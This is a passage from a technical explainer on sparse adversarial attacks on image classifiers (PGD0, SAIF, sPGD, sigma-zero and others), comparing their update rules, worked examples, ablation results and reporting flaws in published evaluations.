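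The learning appears to matter more than the smaller choice of colours. Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS the same fixed random colours and compared this version with the original and with BruSLeAttack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, using a chosen target class and a budget of about 500 pixels. After 4,000 queries the success rate was 69.3% for the original Sparse-RS, 67.3% for the fixed-colour version and 88.6% for BruSLeAttack. After 10,000 queries the rates were much closer, at 94.3%, 93.8% and 97.7%. BruSLeAttack's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer queries, at least on ordinary models. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with 16 pixels and only 500 queries, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 points more than Sparse-RS did. These tests don't show how the two would compare on robust models after 10,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues still counted BruSLeAttack among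 the state-of-the-art attacks in 2026.

*GreedyPixel* visits pixels in the order its surrogate model supplies instead of drawing them at random. At each pixel it uses eight queries to try every combination of the largest allowed increase or decrease in the three channels, so it does not rely on luck to find the right colour. But the attack has no fixed k and never restores a pixel to its original colour, so the set of changed pixels can only grow, by at most one pixel for every eight queries. It stays sparse by starting with the pixels that seem most important and stopping at the first misclassification. Its evaluation allowed 20,000 queries, enough to change every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, so its success rate does not measure robustness at a given pixel budget unless the evaluator also counts the changed pixels.

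## How do PGD0 and SAIF use gradients under a pixel limit?

PGD0 and SAIF both follow the gradient. PGD0 changes every pixel and then undoes all but k of the changes. SAIF replaces the pixel limit with a looser, convex one, so it never has to undo any changes.

### PGD0

Croce and Hein introduced PGD0 in the same paper as CornerSearch. Each iteration moves the whole image in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss L, then moves to the nearest image that respects the pixel budget:

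$$z^{(i)} = x^{(i-1)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(x^{(i-1)})}{\|\nabla L(x^{(i-1)})\|_1}, \qquad x^{(i)} = P_k(z^{(i)})$$

Dividing the gradient by its l1 norm makes the absolute changes in each step add up to η, however large or small the gradient is. The projection P_k first clips every colour channel to the range from 0 to 1. It then calculates a gain for each pixel i by adding over its channels j:

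$$\phi_i = \sum_j (z_{ij} - x_{ij})^2 - \sum_j (z_{ij} - \bar z_{ij})^2$$

Here x is the original image, z the image after the gradient step and z̄ its clipped version. The first sum is the squared distance from z at pixel i if the pixel returns to its original colour, and the second is the squared distance if it keeps its clipped colour. The gain is the difference, so the nearest allowed image has the clipped colours at the k pixels with the largest gains and the original colours everywhere else.

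Suppose an image has four grey pixels, all at 0.5, and the attack can change at most one pixel and uses a step size of 1.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised gradient | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Value after the step | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Gain | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Value after the projection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The step moved the pixels by a total of 1.0, and the projection undid 0.6 of that. On a CIFAR-10 image with k = 20, the projection restores at least 1,004 of the 1,024 pixels in every iteration.

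The second iteration shows how the attack can get stuck. Suppose the normalised gradient at the new image is 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for D. The loss is now four times as sensitive to B as to A, but A moves from 0.9 to 1.0, while B has been reset and moves from 0.5 to 0.9. Their gains are 0.25 and 0.16, so A stays in the support. A pixel outside the support is reset after each iteration, so it can enter only if a single step gives it a larger gain than a pixel already in the support.

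Longer steps make such a replacement easier. If the second step were twice as long, B's gain would be 0.55 and A's 0.35, so B would replace A. Long steps also change what the gain measures. If a channel can move only r before it reaches 0 or 1, and the step would move it by a larger amount s, the channel contributes 2rs − r² to the gain. When s is much larger than r, this is close to 2rs, which is proportional to the gradient times r. That product is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the channel moved all the way to its limit.

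Zhong and Liu tested PGD0 with a step size of 120,000/255, or about 471. On a CIFAR-10 image, this moves the 3,072 features by an average of 0.15 each, and features with much larger gradients than average overshoot the allowed range. The attack therefore depends on the gradient to predict the effect of full pixel changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* criticises attacks of this type because the prediction can fail for changes this large.

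In 2019, PGD0 looked like a good attack that needed little compute. Croce and Hein ran it for 20 iterations from each of ten random starts, or 200 gradient steps per pixel limit. On an ordinary MNIST model, it was the strongest attack they tested at limits of four pixels or more. On CIFAR-10, it outperformed SparseFool and came close to CornerSearch. It did less well on the larger photographs of Restricted ImageNet, where its success rate with 100 pixels was 39.3%, against 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch. PGD0 was fast enough to be practical for adversarial training.

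Newer attacks are much stronger. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 20 pixels. The models still classified between 15% and 30% of the images correctly under PGD0, but between 5% and 14% under sparse-AutoAttack.

PGD0 can also limit the size of each change. The projection then clips every channel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1, and calculates the gains as before. SAIF also limits both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change.

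### How SAIF splits the perturbation

SAIF stands for Sparse Adversarial and Imperceptible Attack Framework. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, wanted changes that people would not notice, so they limited both how many values the attack changes and how far each value can move. The attack multiplies a mask s by a magnitude p, entry by entry, and adds the result to the image:

$$\max_{s,\,p}\ L(x + s \odot p) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|s\|_1 \le k, \quad s \in [0,1]^{h \times w \times c}, \quad \|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

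The image has height h, width w and c colour channels. The mask has one entry for each feature, so k counts features and not pixels. No entry of p can exceed ε in absolute value. The paper states ε on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 10 allows a change of about 4% of the full range. Setting ε = 255 adds no restriction beyond the valid range of the image.

The limit on the mask is looser than a true l0 limit. Mask entries can be fractions, and the l1 norm adds them up instead of counting the nonzero entries. If every entry is 0 or 1, the sum and the count are the same. Otherwise the count is higher, so a mask with a sum of k can change more than k features. The advantage is that the set of allowed masks is convex.

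SAIF searches this set with the Frank-Wolfe method. The method uses the gradient to approximate the objective by a linear function, finds the point in the set where that function is best, and moves part of the way there. Because the set is convex, the new point is also in the set and needs no projection.

SAIF's mask update comes from research on explaining model predictions. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, looked for a small set of features that preserves a model's prediction when random values replace the rest, whereas SAIF looks for features that change the prediction.

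### The SAIF updates

At iteration t, SAIF computes the gradient of the loss with respect to both p and s, then finds a best point for each. For an untargeted attack, which tries to raise the loss of the true class, these are

$$v_t = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_p L), \qquad z_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{at the } k \text{ largest positive entries of } \nabla_s L \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

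The first sets every magnitude to its limit in the direction that raises the loss. The second is a mask that selects the k features whose weights the attack would most like to increase, or fewer if fewer than k entries are positive. A targeted attack lowers the loss of a chosen class instead, which reverses the signs. SAIF then moves both variables by the same fraction η_t:

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(v_t - p_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = s_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(z_t - s_{t-1}), \qquad \eta_t = \frac{1}{2^{r_t}\sqrt{t+1}}$$

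In each iteration, the whole number r_t starts at its previous value and increases until the step improves the objective. Each increase halves the step, and r_t never decreases. If r_t stays at zero, the fraction is 0.71 in the first iteration and 0.10 in the hundredth.

The paper's formula for v_t also adds the original image x. Here p is the perturbation and has to stay within ε of zero, whereas adding x would make sense if p were the altered image. An independent implementation on Hugging Face leaves x out, as the formula above does.

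Splitting the perturbation also makes the gradient for each part depend on the other part. The gradient for a mask entry is the image gradient multiplied by the corresponding entry of p, and the gradient for an entry of p is the image gradient multiplied by the corresponding mask entry. A feature with a mask weight of zero therefore gets no gradient for its magnitude. In the Hugging Face code the sign of zero is zero, so that magnitude shrinks by the fraction η_t in each iteration, and the gradient for the feature's mask entry shrinks with it. As a result, a feature that the attack leaves out at first becomes harder to add later. Zhong and Liu report that SAIF gets trapped at poor solutions, and this may be one reason.

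### How averaging spreads the mask

Each new mask is a weighted average of the old mask and z_t. Suppose k = 2 and the attack starts with the first two of five features, then takes one step with η = 0.5 and another with η = 0.4.

| | Feature weights | Sum | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mask | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| First z | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mask after the first step | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 |
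| Second z | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mask after the second step | 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 2 | 4 |

Every mask stays within the l1 limit, but the last one changes four features. The number of changed features can keep growing because each iteration can add up to k new ones, while old weights shrink without reaching zero. With k = 20, a starting mask of 20 features could grow to 420 after 20 iterations. The number stays small only if the attack keeps selecting nearly the same features.

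The published algorithm returns p and s from the last iteration without removing the extra features. The Hugging Face code does the same, although it also reports how many features changed. Imtiaz and colleagues say they report success rates for perturbations with at most k non-zero features, but the published algorithm does not guarantee this limit. Anyone using SAIF to measure sparse robustness therefore needs to count the changed features, or keep only k of them and run the model again, because removing the others may restore the correct classification.

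### SAIF's own results

Imtiaz and colleagues tested SAIF against two standard models, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, on 5,000 ImageNet validation images scaled to 299 by 299. They allowed 100 iterations, but the attack usually converged in about 20. The table shows some of the untargeted success rates on Inception-v3. GreedyFool is a white-box attack that makes a perturbation sparse in stages. The last column shows PGD0 with the added magnitude limit.

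| ε (out of 255) | k (features) | SAIF | GreedyFool | SparseFool | PGD0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 50 | 90.05% | 16.57% | 15.37% | 3.63% |
| 255 | 100 | 100% | 35.33% | 32.14% | 5.65% |
| 100 | 50 | 60.26% | 10.18% | 9.98% | 3.29% |
| 100 | 100 | 90.03% | 23.15% | 27.54% | 5.22% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 89.02% | 40.52% | 38.92% | 11.21% |

With 50 features, lowering ε from 255 to 100 cut SAIF's success rate by about 30 percentage points. When each change had to be very small, SAIF needed far more features, although 1,000 is only 0.37% of the features in an image of this size. SAIF had the highest success rate in almost every setting. One exception was ε = 100 with ten features, where SAIF never succeeded and GreedyFool succeeded 2.39% of the time.

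SAIF's lead was also large for targeted attacks, with the target class chosen at random. With ε = 255 and 200 features on Inception-v3, SAIF succeeded on 84% of images, while the next best attack, Homotopy-Attack, succeeded on 18.23%. SAIF took an average of 15 seconds per image on ImageNet, and Homotopy-Attack took 1,500 seconds.

These leads may be overstated. Homotopy-Attack reached 100% on Inception-v3 with 1,000 features but 0% on ResNet-50 at every setting, which suggests a problem with how it ran on that model. PGD0 succeeded on only 12.25% of images on ResNet-50 with 200 features and ε = 255, but in the Sparse-RS experiments it reached a robust error of 81.2% on a ResNet-50 with 50 pixels, which is at most 150 features. The models and settings differ, but the gap is too large for the SAIF comparison to be a good guide to PGD0's strength.

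On CIFAR-10, Imtiaz and colleagues report that SAIF fooled an ordinary VGG-16 model on 91.2% of images with k = 1, a change to one colour channel of one pixel. SparseFool fooled it on 10.78% and GreedyFool on none. SAIF's result is hard to reconcile with CornerSearch's on a different ordinary CIFAR-10 model. CornerSearch tried every corner colour at every pixel and needed a median of two pixels, so one pixel was enough for at most about half of the images. If SAIF's averaged masks changed more than one feature, that could explain its success rate, but the paper does not report how many features the final perturbations contained.

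The paper also uses SAIF to show which parts of an image a model is sensitive to. It divides the overlap between the mask and a box around the main object by the area that the two cover together. SAIF scored 0.126 in untargeted attacks, and the other attacks scored 0.006 or less. SAIF's score makes it unclear how sparse the masks were. The score cannot exceed the size of the mask divided by the size of the box, so a mask with 200 entries could score 0.126 only if the box had at most about 1,590 entries, or roughly 40 by 40 pixels. Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually much larger. However, the paper is inconsistent about the budget and in one place gives it as 2,000, which would allow a box of 126 by 126 pixels.

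### SAIF without a magnitude limit

Zhong and Liu tested SAIF under a pixel budget alone. According to their appendix, they ran one untargeted attack and nine targeted ones, enough to cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10, and gave each 300 iterations instead of the original 100. They limited p as in sPGD, requiring only that every channel of the altered image stay between 0 and 1. SAIF could therefore turn any pixel black or white, so a tighter magnitude limit cannot explain its weak results. On one model, for example, robust accuracy was 40.4% under SAIF and 5.3% under sparse-AutoAttack.

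The number of iterations was also reasonable. The ten attacks had 3,000 iterations in total and each version of sPGD had 10,000, but Zhong and Liu say they ran every attack for 10,000 iterations or until its performance converged. By iteration 300, SAIF moves at most 6% of the way to the new point in each step, so more iterations would probably have changed little.

The test is still a poor match for what SAIF was designed to do. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Chen, Zhou and colleagues note that projected gradient descent tends to end near or on the boundary of the allowed set, which makes the distortion large. They developed their attack to avoid this, and Imtiaz and colleagues chose the Frank-Wolfe method for SAIF partly for the same reason. Staying inside the boundary helps to hide a perturbation, but it has no benefit under a pixel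 budget. A pixel with a mask weight of 0.3 makes only 30% of its possible change and still counts as one full pixel. The scores are therefore useful evidence of how well SAIF tests robustness to a few unrestricted pixel changes, but little evidence of how well it finds changes that people would miss.

SAIF's original mask has a separate entry for each colour channel, but Zhong and Liu count pixels, and they do not explain in their appendix how they adapted the mask or reduced it to k pixels. If they removed the extra pixels only at the end, the attack would have optimised a perturbation that it could not use in full. Choosing exactly k pixels before each evaluation of the model would avoid this problem.

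## How does sPGD choose pixels and values together?

sPGD takes from SAIF the idea of splitting a perturbation into a mask and a set of values, but it selects exactly k pixels before every evaluation of the model. Zhong and Liu write the perturbation as

$$\delta = p \odot m, \qquad m \in \{0,1\}^{h \times w \times 1}, \qquad \|m\|_0 \le k$$

The magnitude p stores a change for every colour channel of every pixel, and the only restriction is that x + p must be a valid image. The mask m has one entry per pixel, which switches all three channels on or off together, whereas SAIF's mask has a separate entry for each channel. Pixels outside the mask also have stored changes, which take effect as soon as the attack selects those pixels.

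### One iteration

A mask of zeros and ones cannot change gradually, so sPGD keeps a score for each pixel, which can be any real number, and derives the mask from the scores. It starts with random magnitudes and random scores. In each iteration it runs the model forward and backward once on the current image and then makes three updates:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_p)\big), \qquad \tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta\,\frac{g_{\tilde m}}{\|g_{\tilde m}\|_2}, \qquad m \leftarrow \text{top}_k\big(\sigma(\tilde m)\big)$$

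m̃ is the array of scores, and g_p and g_m̃ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the magnitudes and the scores. Π clips p so that the image stays valid. The sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, and top_k sets the k highest values to 1 and the rest to 0.

sPGD updates p with the same step as the standard l-infinity attack. The mask enforces the pixel limit, so the allowed magnitudes form a box, which is convex. With α = 0.25, a channel can cross its whole range in four iterations. The step size stays constant, unlike SAIF's, which shrinks during the run.

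Each update also moves the scores by a fixed distance, β, because it divides their gradient by its length. Zhong and Liu set β to 0.25 times the square root of the number of pixels, so the root-mean-square change per score is 0.25. For a CIFAR-10 image, β is 8. If the gradient's length is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, the attack leaves the scores unchanged so that they do not grow without limit.

sPGD's scores carry over from one iteration to the next, so a pixel outside the mask can gain score over several iterations until it is selected, whereas PGD0 selects pixels based on a single step. SAIF's fractional weights also carry over, but they change the image immediately, while sPGD's scores affect the image only when they change which pixels are selected.

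sPGD keeps every step, including those that lower the loss, and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. SAIF instead shortens its step until the objective improves.

### A gradient for the selection step

Updating the scores requires a gradient, but selecting the top k doesn't provide a useful one. If a pixel's score rises from 0.6 to 1.4 and still falls short of the top k, its mask entry stays at 0. The derivative is therefore zero except where two pixels swap places, where it is undefined, so an attack that used the true derivative would never change its scores.

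sPGD selects the top k pixels when it runs the model forward, but ignores the selection when it computes the gradient, as if the mask were σ(m̃). Machine-learning researchers call this kind of substitution a straight-through estimator. The gradient for a pixel's score is then

$$g_{\tilde m} = \sigma'(\tilde m) \sum_{c} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_c}\, p_c$$

where the sum runs over the pixel's colour channels. Each term multiplies the slope of the loss in that channel by the stored change, so the sum estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack applied the stored colour in full. sPGD therefore shares PGD0's reliance on a local slope to predict the effect of a large change.

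The sigmoid is an increasing function, so it preserves the ranking of pixel scores and matters only through its derivative σ′, which is 0.25 at a score of 0 and about 0.018 at a score of 4 or −4. For the same estimated benefit, a score at 4 or −4 therefore changes about 14 times less than a score at 0. This helps keep high-scoring pixels in the mask, but it also slows the return of pixels whose scores have fallen far.

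### Sparse and unprojected gradients

There are two versions of sPGD, which differ only in the gradient they use for the magnitudes:

$$g_p = \nabla_\delta L \odot m \quad \text{(sparse)}, \qquad \tilde g_p = \nabla_\delta L \odot \sigma(\tilde m) \quad \text{(unprojected)}$$

The sparse gradient is the true gradient. A pixel outside the mask doesn't affect the model's output, so its magnitude gets a gradient of zero and doesn't change. With k = 20 on CIFAR-10, the sparse gradient updates at most 60 of the 3,072 magnitudes in each iteration. The unprojected gradient isn't restricted to the selected pixels, so it can update all of them. Zhong and Liu took the idea for the unprojected gradient from research on pruning neural networks, where methods learn an importance score for every weight and update the scores using the whole network instead of only the part they would keep.

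Selected pixels take the same step under the projected and unprojected gradients. The sigmoid weights in the unprojected gradient are always positive and the update uses only the gradient's sign, so every magnitude moves by α regardless of the pixel's score. The two versions differ only in what happens to the colours stored outside the mask.

Those colours determine the scores. Suppose an unselected grey pixel has a value of 0.4 and a stored change of −0.3, which would darken it, but brightening it would raise the loss. The slope is then positive and the stored change negative, so the pixel's score falls. The sparse gradient leaves the stored change at −0.3, so the score keeps falling even though the pixel would be useful in a different colour. The unprojected gradient moves the stored change to −0.05, 0.2, 0.45 and finally 0.6, where the pixel is white. The score starts to rise once the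 change is positive.

Zhong and Liu describe the sparse gradient as better at exploitation (improving the current perturbation) and the unprojected gradient as better at exploration (trying alternatives). The example suggests that this is because the sparse gradient leaves many outside pixels with unsuitable colours, which lowers their scores. The mask therefore tends to stay the same while the attack refines the selected pixels. The unprojected gradient gives outside pixels promising colours, so they are more likely to enter the mask. The sparse gradient's problem is worse in SAIF, because SAIF's magnitudes shrink towards zero where the mask weight is zero.

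A single run of sPGD uses either the sparse or the unprojected gradient throughout. *SegPAR* (2026), a paper on attacking models that label every pixel of an image, describes sPGD as using both, which is true only of an evaluation that runs the attack twice. Neither version is always stronger. With 20 pixels, the sparse version left 9.0% of images correctly classified on one CIFAR-10 model trained against l-infinity perturbations, and the unprojected version left 15.6%. On a model trained against l2 perturbations, the unprojected version was slightly stronger, leaving 8.5% compared with 9.1% for the sparse version.

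Running both versions usually adds little compared with running the better one alone, although Zhong and Liu call them complementary. In the 13 CIFAR-10 tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the sparse version was stronger in nine and the unprojected version in four. Counting an image as broken if either version broke it lowered robust accuracy by at most 1.4 points compared with the better version alone. The main benefit of running both is that an evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which will work better, which matters because the gap between them reached almost ten points.

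### When the mask stops changing

The mask depends only on the order of the scores, so the scores can change for several iterations without changing the selection. The table shows five pixels with k = 2. Each update has a length of 0.56, the value that the rule for β gives for a five-pixel image.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −1.1 | A, B |
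| After iteration 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 | A, B |
| After iteration 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 | A, B |
| After iteration 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.8 | A, B |
| New random scores | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | D, E |

In the first three iterations, the attack can improve the colours of A and B, but it tests no other pair. If no colours for A and B fool the model, those iterations help only if the scores eventually select a different pair. sPGD therefore replaces all the scores with random ones once the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, a step that has no equivalent in SAIF.

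Reinitialising the scores discards the progress that pixels have made towards entering the mask. Pixel C, for example, had climbed from 0.6 to 1.4, only 0.1 behind B, and might have entered in the next iteration. sPGD keeps the magnitudes p, so any colours it has already improved are still there when it selects those pixels again. Under the sparse gradient, reinitialisation also gives pixels with unsuitable colours a chance to enter the mask, where the attack can correct them.

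Each new mask must stay unchanged for three further iterations before sPGD reinitialises it, so a run of 10,000 iterations can draw new scores up to about 2,500 times. When the mask often stops changing, sPGD behaves like a long series of short searches that share one set of stored colours.

### What each part contributes

Zhong and Liu tested the parts of the attack by adding them one at a time to PGD0 without restarts. They used the sparse gradient, a budget of 20 pixels and a CIFAR-10 model that was trained against l1 perturbations and classifies 76.2% of clean images correctly.

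| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% | |
| With separate magnitudes and mask | 58.0% | +8.6 |
| With continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% | −24.1 |
| With random reinitialisation | 18.1% | −15.8 |

By itself, the split that sPGD took from SAIF weakened the attack. It helped only when combined with the continuous scores, which brought the largest improvement. Even before reinitialisation was added, the attack was stronger than the full version of PGD0 and much stronger than SAIF. PGD0 left 37.1% with five restarts and additional targeted attacks, and SAIF left 50.0%.

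The exact settings mattered much less. The next table shows the effect of changing one step size at a time on the same model, with β given as a multiple of the square root of the number of pixels.

| Step size | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, varying α | 19.6% | 18.8% | 18.1% | 18.4% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Robust accuracy, varying β | 20.0% | 19.3% | 18.1% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 21.0% |

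The number of unchanged iterations before reinitialisation, which the paper calls the tolerance, had even less effect. Robust accuracy was 18.1% with a tolerance of one or three and 18.5% with five, seven or ten. So reinitialisation is important in a long run, but its timing makes little difference. All these tests used one model, though, so the same settings may not suit models whose gradients are less reliable.

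Zhong and Liu also use sPGD for adversarial training, with only 20 iterations per image, and here the choice of gradient made a large difference to the finished model's robust accuracy. Training with only the sparse gradient gave 41.5%, and training with only the unprojected gradient gave 39.4%. Switching between them every five epochs (passes through the training data) gave 51.5%, and choosing one at random for each batch of images gave 61.7%. A model can evidently learn to resist one version of the attack without becoming equally robust to the rest of the evaluation.

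Training with a tolerance of three, the standard value for evaluation, gave 51.7%, compared with 61.7% for a tolerance of ten and 60.0% for 20. With only 20 iterations, a tolerance of 20 effectively switches off reinitialisation. A short attack therefore gains little from new random scores and loses a lot if it draws them too often. Models trained with the test budget of 20 pixels reached 34.0%, while those trained with six times as many pixels reached 61.7%.

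### Which loss the attack uses

The loss in the published description appears to differ from the one in the released code. Zhong and Liu name cross-entropy as the loss for sPGD. They also report that adaptive step sizes, momentum, and a loss that divides the margin by a difference between scores did not help with sparse perturbations. All three are features of AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for l-infinity and l2 attacks. The code accompanies an earlier conference paper by Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, and its instructions do not specify the attack's loss.

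*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran sPGD with the settings of the official evaluation script and lists an "adaptive loss" among them. With this loss, the attack uses cross-entropy while the margin is at least 0.5 and lowers the margin directly when it is smaller.

The choice between cross-entropy and the margin loss probably makes little difference in practice. sPGD uses only the signs of one gradient and the direction of the other, so the two losses can produce different steps only if their gradients point in different directions. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class in proportion to its probability. If the scores are 3.0 for cat, 2.6 for dog and 0.5 for ship, dog gets 89% of the weight and ship 11%, while the margin loss uses only dog. One wrong class often dominates like this when an image is close to being misclassified.

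The published results are also similar. Both papers tested both versions of sPGD with 20 pixels on ten of the same CIFAR-10 models, giving 20 pairs of results. Robust accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points in 19 pairs and by 2.8 in the other, although the papers used different numbers of test images. This does not show which loss Zhong and Liu used, because both losses might give similar results. The only direct test is on GRS, where replacing the adaptive loss with cross-entropy changed robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points on five models. GRS accepts a step only if the margin falls, so it may be less sensitive to the choice of loss than sPGD. Anyone reporting sPGD results should state which loss the code used.

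### Rows, patches and other patterns

Zhong and Liu extend the attack to groups of pixels by scoring each possible position of a group instead of each pixel. Selecting a row or column switches on all of its pixels. For a patch or another shape, such as a star or a letter, the attack stamps a small template of zeros and ones onto the mask at every selected position. Where stamps overlap, it sets the mask entry to 1 rather than adding them. The gradient for a position is the sum of the mask gradients of the pixels that the stamp would cover. A 5 by 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and a single-pixel template gives ordinary sPGD. Groups need very different settings, however. On a model trained against sparse attacks, one 5 by 5 patch left a robust accuracy of 58.1% with the usual α = 0.25 but 26.7% with α = 0.0125. The appendix recommends smaller steps and a smaller tolerance,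 but its own results support a larger tolerance, since robust accuracy was 36.1% with a tolerance of three and 26.7% with 50. This is probably because there are few positions to explore, while the colours of 25 neighbouring pixels need many small adjustments to work well together.

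## How does sigma-zero look for the smallest perturbation?

sPGD needs a pixel budget before it starts, because it selects exactly k pixels in every iteration. σ-zero has no budget. It minimises the number of changed features directly, so once it has fooled the model it tries to do so again with fewer changes.

### The objective

A plain count of changed features gives a gradient method nothing to follow, because it drops only when a change reaches exactly zero. Cinà and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth approximation:

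$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

Here d is the number of features and σ is a small constant, 0.001 by default, which gives the attack its name. A change of 0.3 counts as about 0.99, a change of 0.01 as about 0.09, and no change as zero. The attack adds this count, divided by d, to a loss based on the margin m:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \underbrace{\max\big(m(x+\delta),\,0\big) + \mathbb{1}[\text{correctly classified}]}_{\text{zero once the image is misclassified}} + \frac{1}{d}\,\hat\ell_0(\delta)$$

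The middle term is 1 while the model classifies the image correctly and 0 when it doesn't. The smooth count divided by d is always below 1, so any misclassified image scores better than any correctly classified one, however many of its features were changed. The middle term doesn't affect the direction of the search, though, because the attack sets that term's gradient to zero.

The other two terms, the margin and the smooth count, mostly act at different times. While the model classifies the image correctly, the margin supplies nearly all of the gradient. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.3 gives the smooth count a slope of only about 0.00002 after the division by 3,072. Once the model is wrong, the margin term is flat at zero and only the count is left. σ-zero needs no weight to balance the two terms, unlike an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which also adds a loss to a measure of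 size but has to search for a good weight for each image.

### The loop

The attack starts from the unaltered image. In each iteration it computes the gradient g of the objective, divides it by its largest absolute entry, and takes a step of size η:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\Big(x + \delta - \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}\Big) - x$$

The feature with the largest gradient moves by η and the others move less. The attack clips every channel to between 0 and 1, then sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. This last step is necessary because the smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes, each of which counts in full under the true l0 norm.

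The threshold τ starts at 0.3. If the model misclassifies the new image, τ rises by 0.01η, which makes the next perturbation sparser. If not, τ falls by the same amount, which allows more changes. The step size η starts at 1 and decays along a cosine curve, slowly at first. The attack stores the misclassified image with the fewest changed features found so far and returns it at the end.

For example, an image might have four grey features, A, B, C and D, all at 0.5, and a margin of 0.6. Raising A, B, C or D by 1 would lower the margin by 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2 respectively.

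| Iteration | What drives the step | A | B | C | D | Margin | New τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Margin | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Count | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.85 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Margin | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.26 | 0.31 |

In the first iteration, the step would move the features by 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Clipping reduces the first three changes to 0.5, and D's change is set to zero because it falls below the threshold. The model misclassifies the image with three changes, so the attack stores it. In the second iteration, the attack only tries to reduce the number of changed features. It pulls A, B and C towards zero, but with a step of 1 they overshoot and turn black, and the model classifies the image correctly again. The third step brings A and B back to values that cause a misclassification, while C's change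 reaches only +0.1 and is set to zero. The perturbation now has two features, which is the minimum here because changing A alone would leave a margin of 0.1.

In a real image the changes differ more in size, and the smooth count mostly shrinks the smallest ones. For a change δ well above the square root of σ, the slope of the smooth count is close to 2σ/δ³, so it is about 27 times as steep at 0.3 as at 0.9. Late in the run, when η might be 0.05, a step takes a change of 0.32 down to 0.27. This is below the threshold, so the change is set to zero, and the next evaluation shows whether the perturbation works without it.

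A small step also makes it harder to add features. An unchanged feature can enter the perturbation only if one step moves it by at least τ, and no step is longer than η. If τ is still near 0.3 and the cosine curve for η ends near zero, no new feature can enter after roughly 63% of the iterations. From then on, the attack mostly removes features it has already changed, unless a series of failures lowers τ. PGD0 has a similar difficulty because it also resets excluded features after every step.

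According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, sigma-zero's released code uses the Adam optimiser by default. Adam averages the gradients of recent steps and scales each feature's step separately, whereas the published algorithm uses only the current gradient.

### What each part contributes

Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on two CIFAR-10 models with some of its parts switched off. The success rates below include images that the models misclassified before the attack.

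| Normalised gradient | Threshold | Adaptive τ | First model: success with 50 features | First model: median features | Second model: median features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 73.02% | 32 | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 71.66% | 32 | 21 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 39.76% | 65 | 46 |
| No | Yes | No | 13.23% | 505 | 144 |
| No | No | No | 12.95% | 3,004 | 3,064 |
| Yes | No | No | 12.95% | 3,070 | 3,068 |

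The paper labels these models C10 and C5, but the figures for the full attack match those of C3 and C4 in its main results table. The labels cannot be right, because C10 misclassifies 14.29% of unaltered images, so the attack's success rate on it could not be as low as 12.95%. C3 and C4 were trained to resist l1 perturbations, while C5 is an ordinary model on which σ-zero needs to change a median of only five features.

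The threshold is essential. Without it, the attack changes almost all of the 3,072 features, most of them slightly, and the success rate with 50 features is no higher than the share of images the model misclassifies without an attack. Normalising the gradient is the next most important part, halving the median on the first model. Adapting τ makes a large difference only when normalisation is off. With normalisation on, it adds 1.4 points to the success rate with 50 features on the first model and 3.1 on the second.

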